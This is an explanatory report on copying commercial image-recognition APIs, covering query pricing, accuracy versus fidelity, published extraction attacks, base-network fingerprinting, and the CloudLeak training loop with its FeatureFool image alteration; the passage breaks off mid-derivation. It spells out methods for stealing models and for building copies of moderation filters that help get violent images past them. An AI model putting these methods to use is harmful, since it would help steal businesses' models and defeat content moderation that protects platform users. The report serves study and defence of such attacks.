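# Copying commercial vision APIs: customisable and fixed cloud services, and what the queries cost

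## What is a commercial vision API, and what does it mean to copy the model behind it?

A commercial vision API is a paid interface to an image-recognition model that runs on a cloud company's servers. An API (application programming interface) is a fixed format for requests and answers between programs. The customer sends a picture and receives a description of it, such as a list of objects or a warning that the picture shows violence. Vision APIs are a form of machine learning as a service (MLaaS), in which cloud services train models or return predictions for paying users without handing over the model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides MLaaS interfaces into training APIs, which let customers build their own models, and prediction APIs, which return answers. Some vision services are customisable, meaning that customers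 can train their own models, while others give every customer answers from the same fixed model.

In both cases the model stays on the provider's machines, and the customer receives only its answers. Each answer carries a little information about the model, and a customer who collects enough of them can use them to build a working copy.

### One image through a paid service

Rekognition is Amazon's image-analysis service. One of its functions, DetectModerationLabels, is a moderation endpoint, which scores images for nudity, violence or other content that a platform may want to remove. In an example from the developer documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, a customer uploads a file named gun.jpg to Amazon's cloud storage and sends a one-line request that points to it. The service returns two labels, "Weapon Violence" and its parent category "Violence", along with the version number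 of the moderation model. Each label has a confidence score of 97.29618072509766, which indicates the model's level of certainty. By default, the service drops any label that scores below 50 percent, according to AWS's *API ModerationLabel*, so a harmless holiday photo normally produces an empty list.

AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists a rate of $0.0010 per image for the first million images in a month, falling in steps to $0.00025 for very heavy users. At the starting rate, the gun picture costs a tenth of a cent. Running a second function on the same picture counts as a second image. Google Cloud bills its vision service similarly, charging one unit for each feature applied to an image, with the first 1,000 units each month free.

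The customer pays a tenth of a cent and gets two labels and a score, but learns nothing about the network's design, its weights (the numbers set during training) or the pictures Amazon trained it on.

### What the attacker can see

Model extraction means copying a hidden model (the victim model) by training another model (the substitute model) on its answers to queries. The attacker collects images, sends each one to the service, and trains the substitute on the images paired with the service's answers, so the provider in effect labels the attacker's training set. Engineers legitimately use a very similar technique, knowledge distillation, to compress a large model of their own into a smaller one.

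The attacker in this report is an ordinary paying user with black-box access, who can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights, design or training data. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (He, Meng and colleagues, 2019) lists three handicaps for such an attacker, who does not know the architecture or training procedure, cannot get natural data from the same distribution as the training set, and risks being blocked for sending queries too fast. The risk of a block and the price of queries set the query budget, which is the number of queries the attacker can afford or send unnoticed. Published attacks do not always keep to all three handicaps, and many researchers have given their attackers pictures from the victim's own data set.

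The amount of detail in each answer also matters. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sets out a scale from only the name of the most likely class, through scores for the top few classes, to the raw numbers that the network computes before turning them into probabilities. Rekognition's answer to the gun picture falls in the middle. AWS also publishes the full list of moderation labels, so an attacker does not have to guess the classes.

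### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy can be good in two senses, and they are easy to confuse. Write v(x) for the victim's label on image x, s(x) for the substitute's label, and y for the correct one. On a test set of N images:

accuracy = (number of images with s(x) = y) / N

fidelity = (number of images with s(x) = v(x)) / N

Accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the substitute and the victim give the same label, right or wrong. Suppose a moderation model receives ten images. The first five are offensive (O) and the other five are harmless (H).

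| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | O | O | O | O | O | H | H | H | H | H | | |
| Victim | O | O | O | O | H | O | H | H | H | H | 80% | |
| Copy A | O | O | O | O | H | O | H | H | H | H | 80% | 100% |
| Copy B | H | O | O | O | O | H | H | H | H | O | 80% | 60% |

The victim misses image 5 and wrongly flags image 6. Copy A makes the same two mistakes. Copy B makes two different ones, on images 1 and 10, so it disagrees with the victim on four of the ten images, although it is just as accurate. With two labels and two models that are each 80 percent accurate, fidelity can be anywhere from 60 to 100 percent. A model with no errors would have only 80 percent fidelity, because it would not repeat the victim's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues make the general point that accuracy and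 fidelity conflict whenever the victim is imperfect.

They also measured how much fidelity training can achieve. They repeatedly trained copies of a small clothing-picture classifier, using the same answers from the same victim each time. In the most controlled runs, they fixed the random starting weights and the order of the training data, so the only remaining variation came from tiny irregularities in the graphics hardware. Even then, agreement peaked at 93.7 percent on ordinary test images and was 65.7 percent on images of pure random noise. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which images were tested, and a trained copy will probably differ from its victim somewhere even under ideal conditions.

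### Where the idea came from

In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trace research on extracting hidden models back to 1991. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) brought this research to commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on BigML and Amazon Machine Learning, two platforms where customers uploaded data and got a trained model in return. They told the companies about the results in February 2016.

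BigML let the owner of a decision tree charge other users for its predictions. A decision tree is a model that sorts each case through a chain of yes-or-no questions. Tramèr and colleagues uploaded a tree that rated credit applicants and attacked it from a second account. They used the confidence score to identify the branch where a case ended, then changed one feature at a time to see when the score changed. After 1,150 queries and about ten minutes they had the whole tree. On Amazon they copied a model that recognised handwritten digits with 650 queries, in 70 seconds, for seven cents. Both copies matched the originals on every input tested.

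The Amazon attack rests on school algebra. The model was a form of logistic regression, which in its simplest version takes the d numbers that describe an input, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant β, and squeezes the total into a probability:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Taking the logarithm of f/(1 − f) reverses the squeeze and gives back w·x + β. The attacker chose x and has read f off the service's answer, so the only unknowns are the d weights and β. Each answer gives one linear equation in these d + 1 unknowns, so the attacker can solve for them exactly with d + 1 suitably different queries.

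If the model has two inputs, the attacker can copy it with three queries. The attacker sends (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the service returns scores of 0.269, 0.731 and 0.881. Undoing the squeeze turns these into roughly −1, 1 and 2. The first value is β. The second is the first weight plus β, so the first weight is 2. The third is the second weight plus β, so the second weight is 3.

The digit model had ten classes and 64 inputs, so it had 10 × (64 + 1) = 650 unknowns, and Tramèr and colleagues sent 650 queries to copy it. For simpler two-class models they needed 41 queries on average. The number of queries does not depend on the size of the training set. When the researchers used only the labels and not the scores, an older method for linear models needed about 50 times as many queries.

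### Why the algebra fails on image networks

Modern image models are hard to copy by solving equations mainly because they are deep networks, in which each layer feeds the next. Weights from different layers multiply one another and pass through non-linear steps, so the equations for recovering them are not linear. Image size is a smaller obstacle. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so copying a two-class logistic regression on such images would take 150,529 queries, costing about $150 at Rekognition's rate.

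Tramèr and colleagues attacked a very small network, with a single hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 parameters (weights and constants). No formula gives the parameter values, so they searched for them by gradual adjustment. With one query per parameter, the copy agreed with the victim on 98.68 percent of test inputs, and with five per parameter, on 99.96 percent. This kind of search can also get stuck on a solution that is close but not exact. Jagielski and colleagues later attacked an image classifier with 193 million parameters. At five queries per parameter, copying it would require sending 965 million images.

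Even with an unlimited budget, an attacker could not recover the model's exact weights from queries. In a network built from the usual units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, doubling all the weights that lead into a unit and halving those that lead out leaves the output unchanged for every possible input. The most an attacker can hope for is a functionally equivalent copy, one that gives the same output as the original for every input. Jagielski and colleagues proved that even this can be impractical in the worst case. They constructed networks that respond only to a tiny fraction of all possible images, so an attacker may have to try nearly every image to find that fraction. For 8-bit pixels and a network just 30 units wide, this could take on the order of 10^24 queries. No company would deploy such a network, but the proof shows that no method can be guaranteed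 to copy every network with few queries.

Cryptographers have nonetheless made much progress on exact recovery since 2020 by finding the exact inputs at which single units switch on or off. Liu and colleagues recovered the architecture and weights of convolutional networks, the standard design for images, which slides small filters across the picture. Their test networks had two convolutional layers, and the larger was a variant of LeNet-5, a digit reader from the 1990s. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) point out in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that these attacks typically depend on 64-bit arithmetic and on small or simple networks. That puts the larger 16-bit image models in their study out of range, and commercial vision models even further out of range.

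So people who want to copy an image network imitate its behaviour instead of recovering its weights. He and colleagues describe this as a move from solving a puzzle to running a simulation, in which the attacker trains a substitute that behaves like the victim model, using far fewer queries than the parameter count would suggest.

### Why anyone would want a copy

The most obvious motive for copying a model is to avoid paying for every prediction. A platform that checks ten million images a month with Rekognition pays about $7,200 a month at the listed rates. With a copy, it would pay once for the queries needed to make it, and then only for the computing power to run it. Tramèr and colleagues calculated that copying their BigML tree saves money for any customer who needs more than 1,150 predictions. A provider that trains models cheaply and hopes to earn the money back on predictions could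 lose that income if customers copy the models.

Someone who copies a model can also resell its function, while avoiding most of the original owner's work of collecting data, paying for labels and searching for a design that works. Jagielski and colleagues note that this search often costs more than the final training run. The law may do little to protect the owner. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) observes that models are currently protected as trade secrets, and that this protection ends once the secret is out.

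Other attackers copy a model to help them attack the original. With the weights on their own machine, they can test as many small changes to a picture as they like to find ones that mislead the copy, without paying for queries or being seen by the provider. An image altered slightly so that a model's answer changes or becomes uncertain is called an adversarial example. If the copy is similar enough to the original, the altered image will often mislead the original too. A copy can also help to expose training data. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face-recognition model with 41,216 queries, then used the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people in the original's training set. Doing this directly against the original would have taken around 800,000 queries.

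Jagielski and colleagues describe the first kind of attacker as motivated by theft and the second by reconnaissance. Someone who wants to resell moderation could use either copy in the table above, since both are right eight times out of ten. Someone who wants to get a violent picture past the victim's filter needs Copy A, because only Copy A shows that the filter lets image 5 through.

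## How do customisable and fixed services differ, and who is harmed when one is copied?

Who loses from a copied vision model depends largely on who trained it. In the 2020 paper *CloudLeak*, Yu, Yang and colleagues tried to copy the models behind five commercial services, which they grouped by whether customers could train them. Microsoft Custom Vision, IBM Watson Visual Recognition and Google AutoML Vision were customisable. The two fixed services were an emotion detector from Face++, a Chinese face-recognition company, and a detector of not-safe-for-work (NSFW) pictures from the American company Clarifai. All five services ran neural networks that users could not inspect, charged money and returned confidence scores.

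Training a custom model takes little work. A Custom Vision customer uploads pictures, tags them with their own labels and starts the training. According to Microsoft's *What is Custom Vision?*, 50 pictures per label is a good start, although the service is poor at detecting subtle differences such as small cracks or dents. With a fixed service, the provider trains the model. Clarifai, for example, trained its own moderation models, as its *Image Moderation using Artificial Intelligence* explains.

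### Which of the five services still exist

IBM stopped accepting new users of Visual Recognition on 7 January 2021, less than a year after Yu and colleagues presented their attack, and scheduled what remained for deletion on 1 December 2021. Google Cloud shut down the original AutoML Vision on 31 July 2024 and moved its functions to Vertex AI, a broader machine-learning platform. Vertex AI has since become the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, as AI Magazine's *Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) reports. Customers can still train an image classifier there without writing code, according to Google Cloud's *Train and use your own models*.

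Microsoft plans to retire Custom Vision and promises support to existing customers only until 25 September 2028. It suggests that customers either train a conventional classifier in Azure Machine Learning or use a large generative model and describe the categories in a prompt. Microsoft will retire its fixed Image Analysis API on the same day.

It is uncertain whether Clarifai will keep selling the NSFW detector described in its *NSFW Recognition*, which Clarifai last updated in April 2024. The detector returns a probability for each of two labels, safe and not safe for work. In May 2026 the cloud company Nebius (2026) announced that Clarifai's core engineering and research team was joining it, and that it would license Clarifai's technology for running models. The licence excludes Clarifai's older computer vision models, according to BriefGlance's *Nebius Acquires Clarifai Team and Licenses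 IP to Bolster AI Inference Platform*. The present state of the Face++ emotion detector is also uncertain.

### Who pays, who watches and who loses

| | Customisable service | Fixed prediction API |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the training pictures | The customer | The provider |
| Owns the model, for practical purposes | The customer, though often on top of the provider's network | The provider |
| Can send queries | The owner and anyone the owner lets in | Anyone who opens an account |
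| Pays for them | Usually the owner | Whoever sends them |
| Controls the form of the answer | The provider, and the owner in any app built on the model | The provider |
| Can watch the traffic | The provider and the owner, each with a partial view | The provider |
| Loses most from a copy | The customer | The provider, then its other customers |

Whether prices deter copying depends mainly on who pays for the queries. The attacker pays when copying a fixed API, but the owner of a custom model normally pays the provider. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, the owner of a running custom model pays even when nobody sends it a picture. Suppose a chain of garden centres trains a flower recogniser and puts it in a free phone app. Someone who copies the recogniser through the app sends it thousands of flower pictures, and the chain pays to have them labelled, so a price per query does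 not deter this attacker. The old BigML marketplace was an exception, because users paid for the queries there.

The garden centres have one advantage: they control the app. They can show users the name of the flower without the confidence score, and limit each user to a few dozen pictures a day. They also know which user sent each picture. The cloud provider sees the pictures too, but would find it harder to spot the copying because all the queries arrive under the garden centres' account and look like the app's ordinary traffic. Some providers give owners tools for this. Clarifai, for example, offers its customers audit logs that record who did what and with what result.

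The provider of a fixed API sees both the account and the pictures. It also decides what every answer contains, but a change affects all its customers at once. In their conference slides for *CloudLeak*, Jin, Yu and Ho include a diagram of such a service with two goals, a rich prediction API and a confidential model. Rekognition shows how these goals conflict. AWS advises customers to adjust the minimum confidence to their needs and to send doubtful pictures to human reviewers. If AWS stopped returning confidence scores to hinder copying, its honest customers would lose both options.

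Copying a custom model mainly harms the customer who invested in building it. The garden centres lose any lead they gained by collecting and labelling flower pictures. Their cloud provider loses very little, and may even earn more during the copying if it charges by the query. Copying some custom models can also harm the people whose data trained them. If a customer trains a face recogniser on staff photographs, an attacker may be able to use a copy to reconstruct the employees' faces, as Tramèr and colleagues did with a small face-recognition model.

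If a fixed moderation endpoint is copied, the provider could lose fees from customers who switch to the copy. The customers who stay are also at risk because they all rely on one filter, whereas a copy of one customer's flower recogniser threatens only that business. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Content Moderation* lists among its users the photo platforms SmugMug and Flickr, which together have more than 100 million members, and the property-data company CoStar, which checks over 150,000 uploaded pictures a day. A violent picture altered to get past a good copy of Amazon's model may also get past the filter on all of these sites, although some may still catch it because each customer can set its own threshold and add human reviewers.

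### How an outsider reaches a private model

A request to one of the custom endpoints that companies offer today has to carry a credential from the owner's account. Yu and colleagues assumed that once a customer has trained a model in the cloud, other users can query it for a fee "without many restrictions". That was true of BigML's marketplace but describes today's custom endpoints poorly.

On Azure, for example, the sample request in Microsoft's *falconsai-nsfw-image-detection* goes to one customer's address and includes that customer's secret token. Clarifai issues keys that give access only to resources within a scope the customer defines. These rules do not explicitly guarantee that every new custom endpoint is closed to strangers by default, and an owner can always share access. But opening an account with the same provider does not give an attacker the garden centres' token.

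Such an attacker can still use the owner's application, if it is open to the public, within whatever limits the owner has set. The attacker can also use a stolen credential. According to *IBM Watson Visual Recognition Key*, by the identity-security company SailPoint, the holder of a key to IBM's old service could analyse pictures and create and train classifiers. A thief with such a key had a full user's access, including detailed scores, and the owner paid for the thief's use. IBM customers could reduce the danger by restricting which internet addresses could connect to their account.

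Copying a model sometimes requires no queries. Microsoft lets Custom Vision customers export a trained model and run it offline, for example in a phone app that has to work without a signal. Anyone who can get the model file out of the app has the original and doesn't need model extraction.

Fixed APIs have no comparable barrier. A person needs an AWS account to use Rekognition, but can create one during sign-up. The main remaining obstacles are price, rate limits and the risk of being blocked.

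### The network underneath a custom model

Fifty pictures per label are far too few to train a deep image network from scratch. AWS says that one or two can be enough for its customisable service, Custom Labels, to detect a distinctive logo. Services that need so few pictures usually use transfer learning. An engineer takes a network already trained on a huge collection of pictures, keeps its early layers and trains a small new part on the customer's data. Yu and colleagues note that some commercial services work this way, and Clarifai offers transfer learning by name for custom image classifiers.

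The early layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, its features, which describe textures, shapes and objects. The new part, often called the head, turns the features into the customer's labels. So the garden centres' flower recogniser and another firm's traffic-sign reader may be largely the same network with different heads. If the shared part is public and an attacker can identify it, the attacker knows most of the hidden model.

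Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, devised a way to identify it that needs only the top label from each answer. The attacker first downloads the public networks that the victim might have used. For each candidate, write F(x) for the features that it computes from picture x. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph x and looks for a second picture x′ with nearly the same features:

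choose x′ to minimise ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖, with every pixel value between 0 and 255

The search starts from plain grey and adjusts the pixels over 30,000 steps. It runs on the attacker's own computer, so the provider can't see it. The finished x′ often looks like patterned noise to a person, but the candidate network computes almost the same features for it as for the photograph.

Next the attacker sends both pictures to the victim. If the victim uses the candidate's layers and its head computes a function C, the two answers are C(F(x)) and C(F(x′)). The features nearly match, so the labels should too. If the victim uses a different network, x′ is only noise to it and will more often get another label. The attacker repeats the test with many pairs for every candidate and picks the candidate with the largest share of matching labels. If no share reaches a set minimum, the attacker concludes that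 the victim uses none of the candidates. For a victim with c classes, Chen and colleagues set the minimum at 1.5/c or 0.3, whichever is larger, so a two-class victim must match on at least 75 percent of the pairs and a ten-class victim on at least 30 percent.

To test the method, the researchers built 126 classifiers from seven public networks, six image collections and three head designs. With 50 pairs per candidate, they identified the right network every time. That takes 2 × 50 × 7 = 700 queries, or 70 cents at Rekognition's starting rate. Ten pairs per candidate were enough for 120 of the 126 classifiers, and a single pair was enough for 50. The photographs did not have to resemble the victim's training pictures, but when the researchers started from random noise instead, they identified only 82 of the 126, even with 100 pairs per candidate.

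The margin between right and wrong candidates is thinner when the victim has few labels. VGG16 and VGG19 are closely related public networks, but pairs made for VGG19 should not work on a classifier built from VGG16. On three such classifiers with 100 labels, between 4 and 13 percent of the pairs matched anyway. On three that only told dogs from cats, between 66 and 86 percent did. A custom moderation model with two labels would probably behave more like the second group. It might also label nearly every strange picture harmless, and a victim that always gives the same answer matches on every pair for every candidate. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues set aside all matches on the most common label and accepted a result only if at least seven matches remained. With random noise and 100 pairs, this left only 41 results, all of them correct.

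These figures come from favourable conditions, and none of the 126 victims was a live service. In the main experiment, the list included the right network, the attacker knew how many of its layers the victim used, and the victim's owner had left those layers unchanged. Accuracy generally fell as the researchers retrained more of the borrowed layers. When they dropped the last two blocks of layers from the borrowed network without telling the attacker, the method identified the right network for 83 of 126 victims. When the true network was not on the list, the method correctly gave no answer for 13 of 18 victims and wrongly named a network for the other five. It also wrongly named a network for five of 36 classifiers that the researchers had trained from scratch.

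A commercial provider may also build its custom models on a network that it has never published. The method cannot start in that case, because the attacker needs the candidate network's weights to compute F. An attacker might get around this by training a cheap Custom Vision model on any pictures, exporting it and studying the layers that came with it. If other customers' models use the same layers, one set of picture pairs would work against all of them, since the pairs depend on the shared network and not on anyone's labels. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the exported network may differ from the one that runs in the cloud.

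### What knowing the base network is worth

Chen and colleagues also measured how much discovering the victim's base network helps with copying. They attacked four ten-class image classifiers, each built on a different public network, and trained substitutes on the victims' top labels. With at least 10,000 queries, substitutes that started from the victim's own base network had higher accuracy and fidelity than those that started from the wrong one. They also clearly beat substitutes that had the right design but were trained from scratch. The head mattered less, and a substitute could do fairly well even with a different head design from the victim's.

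In one special case the gain is much larger. Suppose the owner left the borrowed layers unchanged and added only a logistic regression on top. The model's score is then

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·F(x) + β))

which is the equation that Tramèr and colleagues solved, with F(x) in place of the raw picture. An attacker who knows the network can compute F(x) at home and solve for w and β in the same way. ResNet18, one of the seven networks in the experiment, produces 512 features, so 513 scored answers are enough, about 51 cents' worth, where raw pixels would take 150,529. This is the ideal case. It requires exact scores and the same resizing of pictures as the service uses, and it breaks down if the owner has retrained the borrowed layers or used a head with several layers.

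Identifying the network can expose the customer to other attacks, even though it does not reveal the head, the customer's pictures or any changes to the borrowed layers. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker altered a picture so that its features resembled those of another class, which made the head give the wrong label. They also cite a method for planting a hidden flaw in a public network so that models built on it inherit the flaw. Their own method identified such networks only fairly well, picking the right one for 19 of 27 classifiers built on tampered networks and 15 of 27 built on the clean versions.

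Someone who publishes a network can also use the same test legitimately, to check whether a stranger's product contains it. For owners who would rather not be identified, Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on 21 classifiers that the attack had identified. Cropping each incoming picture slightly and resizing it reduced the number identified to 13, but average accuracy fell from 77.5 to 72.3 percent. Retraining the whole model so that its features moved away from the public network's reduced the number to 7, with no loss of accuracy. A customer of a cloud service can crop pictures in its own app, but retraining the base is usually up to the provider.

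### Services that are both

The same company can sell both customisable and fixed services, and some newer products combine the two. Microsoft's moderation service, Azure AI Content Safety, has ready-made classes for sexual, violent, hateful and self-harm content, each with several severity levels. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, customers can also define their own categories and upload examples to train the service to find similar text or pictures. Users of Amazon's Rekognition can call the ready-made moderation model or, as AWS suggests, train a separate one with Custom Labels, for instance to blur logos in a live broadcast. Amazon has also offered adapters, small add-ons that customers train to adjust the ready-made moderation model to their own pictures.

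Copying a customisable service can harm both the provider and the customer. For example, a dating site might add a category for pictures of money to catch scammers. The site owns that category in the sense that it chose the examples. An attacker who copies the site's filter takes those choices and much of the provider's general knowledge of what nude or violent pictures look like. How much of each the attacker gets depends on which pictures they send.

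The overlap is unusually clear at Nyckel, a smaller company whose NSFW classifier sorts pictures into five categories. Visitors can try the classifier without signing up, according to Nyckel's *Pretrained computer vision classifier*. Customers can clone it, change the labels and run the result at a private address that requires a token. An attacker could start copying one of these private versions by copying the public one. If the customer had changed only a label or two, much of the work would be done before the attacker sent any pictures to the private endpoint.

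The most extreme cases are private endpoints that serve public models. The Azure page that shows the customer's token is for a moderation model that anyone can download from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The token only stops other people from running up the owner's bill. An attacker who recognised the model could download it instead of copying it through the endpoint.

### Two kinds of victim, two kinds of evidence

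Researchers cannot easily get permission to attack someone else's custom model, so they train their own and attack that. Yu and colleagues trained one of their Microsoft victim models on about 39,000 pictures of 43 kinds of traffic sign from a public research collection, and another on 6,146 pictures of 102 kinds of flower. Both collections came with separate test pictures and correct labels, so the researchers knew what each victim had learned and could test both it and its copy on pictures of the same subjects.

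Yu and colleagues did not know what pictures Face++ and Clarifai had used, and neither company supplied a test set, so the researchers assembled their own. They used 1,010 pictures in seven categories for the emotion detector and about 1,000 from the code-sharing site GitHub for the NSFW detector. If most of the pictures in an NSFW test set are plainly pornographic or plainly innocent, a mediocre copy will agree with the original almost every time. The test will then be a poor measure of how the copy handles swimwear, breastfeeding or classical sculpture, the kinds of pictures on which a real moderation team spends much of its time.

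The attacks on fixed services were more realistic in how the attacker got access. Yu and colleagues used Face++ and Clarifai as any paying customer would. For the custom services, they supplied the data, owned the model and attacked it themselves, so they never had to get past an owner's app or obtain a stranger's token. They also used public pictures. A real owner's private photographs might be much harder to imitate, and an attacker who didn't know the list of labels would have to discover it from the model's answers. The custom-service results therefore show that someone with access can copy the model, but not how often an outsider would get that access.

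A different weakness of fixed services as evidence is that they change. AWS regularly improves its moderation model, so each answer includes a version number. A copy made in March imitates the March version, and its fidelity may drop after the next update even if the attacker made no mistake. A researcher who trains a custom victim can leave it unchanged for the whole experiment, as long as the provider keeps the service running. IBM and Google have closed the customisable services that Yu and colleagues used, so nobody can repeat those two attacks on the original systems.

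## How can a hidden image classifier be copied with a few thousand queries?

In the simplest form of model extraction, the attacker trains the substitute on the victim's answers to whatever pictures are available. Suppose an attacker wants to copy the garden centres' flower recogniser and has n flower pictures, x₁ to xₙ. For each picture, the service returns a score for every class. Write v_c(x) for the victim's score for class c, and s_c(x) for the substitute's. The attacker adjusts the substitute's weights to make the following quantity, the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible:

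L = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_c v_c(xᵢ) · ln s_c(xᵢ)

Suppose the victim scores one picture 0.9 for daisy and 0.1 for sunflower. A substitute that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.55 on that picture. The loss drops to 0.33 if the substitute gives 0.9 and 0.1, but rises again to 0.47 if it gives 0.99 and 0.01. The loss is lowest when the two sets of scores match. If the service returns only the label, the attacker has to train on scores of 1 for daisy and 0 for everything else. The loss then keeps falling as the substitute's daisy score rises towards 1, and the copy never learns that the victim's score was only 0.9.

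The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, takes a few pictures at a time, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

This plain attack works, but it can use millions of pictures. In *Copycat CNN* (2018), Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues copied Microsoft's Emotion API, a fixed service, without trying to pick informative pictures. They sent 65,660 face pictures in one run and 3,420,662 pictures of unrelated things in another. Yu and colleagues used between 1,500 and 3,320 queries in each of their largest runs. They relied on transfer learning, which reduces how much the substitute has to learn, and active learning, which tries to get more information from each answer.

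### Starting from a trained network

An attacker can use transfer learning, as customisable services do. Yu and colleagues downloaded well-known public networks and retrained only the last few layers on the victim model's outputs, so the substitute did not have to learn edges, textures and shapes from paid queries.

The traffic-sign model is a modified version of VGG19, a 19-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. One of its later layers is replaced by a 480-unit layer that combines features from two levels of the network. This new layer is followed by a layer of 4,096 units and an output layer with one unit for each of the 43 signs.

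The two retrained top layers alone still have about 2.1 million weights, or roughly a thousand for each of the 2,150 queries in the largest traffic-sign run. That is far too few queries to solve for the weights, and a huge number of different settings would fit the answers equally well. The copy can still work on new pictures because the frozen layers already give similar signs similar features, so a rough division of those features into 43 regions may be good enough.

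The quality of the copy depends partly on the network the attacker starts with. Yu and colleagues got their worst copies from AlexNet, the oldest and simplest network they tried. Their best copy of the emotion detector came from VGGFace, a network already trained to recognise 2,622 people. They advise an attacker who does not know the victim model's design to pick a complex network trained on a related task.

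A good pretrained network thus gives the attacker prior knowledge, so the attack looks cheaper than it would without one. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that 29 of them did not include which weights the substitute started from. Of the other 18, nine started from scratch, seven started from a pretrained network, and two tried both.

### Asking where the copy is unsure

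In active learning, a model helps to choose which examples someone should label next. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that model extraction is nearly the same problem, with the cloud service replacing the human labeller. One advantage of the service is that it returns an answer even for artificial pictures that look like nothing in particular, which people struggle to label.

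An attacker who chooses queries well needs far fewer of them, as a one-dimensional example shows. A crude filter might measure only the share of skin-coloured pixels in a picture, a number between 0 and 1, and flag every picture above a secret threshold. An attacker who tries random values needs about a thousand queries to locate the threshold to within a thousandth. Testing the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range with each query, so ten queries are enough.

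The same kind of saving exists for linear models with more inputs. For a model with d inputs and an accepted error rate of ε, the number of labelled points an attacker needs grows roughly as d/ε if the points are random, and as d · ln(1/ε) if they are well chosen and the inputs are distributed in certain ways. With 480 inputs and an error rate of 1 percent, ignoring constant factors, that is 48,000 random points or about 2,200 chosen ones.

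With an image network, there is no gap to halve, so the attacker needs another rule for choosing. The one that Yu and colleagues adopted is called least confidence. From a pool U of unlabelled pictures, the attacker sends the one whose highest score is lowest:

x* = argmin over x in U of max_c s_c(x)

If the substitute's top scores for three pictures are 0.97, 0.80 and 0.41, the attacker sends the third. The victim will probably give the first picture the same label as the substitute does, in which case the answer would hardly change the copy. The paper's formula uses the victim's weights rather than the substitute's, but an attacker cannot see those and would have to pay for a query to learn the victim's confidence in a picture. In practice, the attacker therefore has to choose pictures using the substitute's scores.

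Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a version of this rule on kernel support vector machines, small classifiers that can draw a curved boundary between two classes. In each round they generated random points, sent the victim only the one closest to the substitute's boundary, and retrained the substitute. This was 5 to 224 times as efficient as the method of Tramèr and colleagues, which also looked for points near the boundary but queried the victim at every step of the search. But on decision trees, the newer approach was about as efficient as the older one.

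A known weakness of the rule is that it tends to pick similar pictures. If the substitute cannot distinguish two kinds of lily, the 500 pictures with the lowest confidence may nearly all be lilies, and the attacker pays for 500 queries to learn mostly about the boundary between those two kinds.

### The training loop in CloudLeak

Yu and colleagues tried to get around this by making uncertain pictures instead of finding them. They took ordinary, varied pictures and altered each one until the substitute became unsure of it or changed its answer. Their loop goes like this:

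1. Download a pretrained network and give it an output layer with one unit for each of the victim's classes. This is the first substitute.
2. Draw a random batch of pictures of the right kind, such as flowers.
3. Alter each picture slightly to make an adversarial example against the current substitute.
4. Send the altered pictures to the victim and record its answers.
5. Retrain the substitute's last layers on the altered pictures, paired with those answers.
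6. Return to step 2 with a fresh batch, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Only step 4 uses queries, because the attacker does everything else on their own computer. Five rounds of 500 pictures would take 2,500 queries.

The attacker gives each altered picture the label the victim returns, even if the original picture had a different one. Suppose the attacker alters a picture of a daisy until the substitute classifies it as a sunflower. If the victim still classifies it as a daisy, the attacker has found a mistake in the substitute, which step 5 corrects. If the victim also classifies it as a sunflower, the two models share a weakness, and the substitute keeps it. Both outcomes bring the substitute closer to the victim, which is useful to an attacker who wants fidelity.

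The paper is slightly inconsistent about how it uses active learning. The text describes making a pool of altered pictures with varying confidence and sending only the least certain ones, but the printed algorithm sends every altered picture. A separate selection step may be largely unnecessary, since the alteration is meant to produce pictures near the boundary.

For step 3, Yu and colleagues compared four ways of altering pictures, with unaltered random pictures as a baseline. Projected gradient descent changes the pixels in many small steps that each make the substitute's answer worse, while keeping the total change within a limit. The Carlini-Wagner method searches for the smallest change that gives a wrong answer with a chosen degree of confidence. The feature adversary method makes the picture's internal features resemble those of a different picture, without using the final answer.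 The fourth method, FeatureFool, was their own.

### How FeatureFool alters a picture

FeatureFool starts with a source picture and a guide picture from another class. In their conference slides, Yu and colleagues show a neutral face as the source and a happy face as the guide. The method changes the neutral face slightly so that the features the network extracts from it are closer to those of the happy face.

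Write x for the source, g for the guide and x′ for the altered picture. Let φ(x) be the features that the substitute computes from x at a chosen layer, d a distance between pictures, and D a distance between sets of features. FeatureFool then solves:

minimise d(x′, x) + λ · T(x′), with every pixel value between 0 and 1

T(x′) = max( D(φ(x′), φ(g)) − D(φ(x′), φ(x)) + M, 0 )

The distance d keeps the altered picture x′ looking like the source. T is called a triplet loss because it compares three pictures. It is large when the features of x′ are close to the source's and shrinks as they approach the guide's. The number λ sets how much visible change the attacker will accept for a given shift in features.

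M is the margin, and its effect is easiest to see with a single feature. Suppose the source has a feature value of 0, the guide has 10, and the altered picture has z, somewhere in between. The triplet loss is then:

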